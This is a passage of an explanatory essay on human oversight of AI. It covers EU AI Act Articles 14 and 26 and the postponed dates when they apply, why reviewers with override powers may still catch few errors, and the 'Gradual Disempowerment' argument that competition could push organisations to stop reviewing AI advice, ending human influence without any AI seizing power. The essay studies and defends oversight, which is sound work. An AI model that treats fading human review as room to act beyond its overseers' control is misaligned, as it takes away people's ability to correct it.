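Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The overseers must be able to understand a system's abilities and limits, interpret its output, stay alert to automation bias, disregard or reverse its recommendations, and stop it. Under Article 26, organisations that use such systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. When a system identifies someone remotely from their face or other bodily features, two people must normally confirm the match separately before anyone acts on it.

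These duties were due to apply from August 2026. The National Law Review reports in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) that an amending law, in force since 27 July, postponed them. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as hiring, credit scoring and policing, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as lifts.

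Article 14 partly answers Green's objection, because it requires effective oversight and names automation bias as a danger. But reviewers who can override a system may not do so at the right times. A company could train its reviewers, give them a stop button and still find that they catch hardly any errors. Regulators could ask for the results of tests with planted errors, which would show both *c* and *f*.

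Most strategic advice probably falls outside the Act's high-risk rules. The high-risk list includes systems that sort emergency patients by urgency, so the hospital group would need trained overseers to use one. It doesn't include systems that advise a board on closing a dozen clinics, although that advice could affect many more patients. The Act also exempts systems used only for military purposes.

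### Many approvals at once

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that people in general could lose control even if every board reviewed its AI advice well. It starts from the observation that economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they depend on them. Companies need workers and customers, and states need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, all of whom can withhold their cooperation.

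If AI systems can do this work more cheaply, competition will push organisations to use them. The organisations then depend less on people, so strikes, boycotts and refusals become less effective. When people lose influence in one area, they can lose it in others too, as when companies that need few workers use their wealth to shape laws. Kulveit and colleagues think this could end in a permanent loss of human influence, even if no AI system seizes power and every decision looks reasonable.

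Under the review formula, this could happen one board at a time. Once a system is right 99 per cent of the time, a reviewer improves its decisions only if the share of errors she corrects is more than 99 times the share of good advice she overturns. Few people could manage that, so each board has a good reason to stop reviewing. If the hospital group, its insurers and the health ministry all stop reviewing, a patient who wants her clinic back may find that people at every level still have the authority to approve a different decision but no longer know how to reach one.

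If every board and citizen had a well-behaved AI adviser that served their interests, it could warn them that they were giving away too much. A common reply is that this would prevent the problem, but a board may understand the danger and still fear losing to a rival that reviews less. Advisers would help more if they also made it easier for rivals to agree on limits, though it is uncertain whether they would.

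Others reply that people will own the AI systems and so keep both the profits and the control. That protects owners better than everyone else, and many people own very little. Ownership also gives only a formal right to control. Shareholders who can't judge what their company's systems are doing may still collect dividends, but they have about as little control as a board that approves every plan.

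Governments may also have reasons to look after people other than needing them. Rich democracies support pensioners and disabled people who will never work again. Kulveit and colleagues could answer that these people vote, and that most of the taxes funding their support still come from other people's work. They compare the future they fear to states that live on oil money and can neglect their citizens. Norway has remained a democracy with a lot of oil, but it was already one when it found the oil. This suggests that strong institutions can survive when a government needs its people's taxes less, provided that people build them first.
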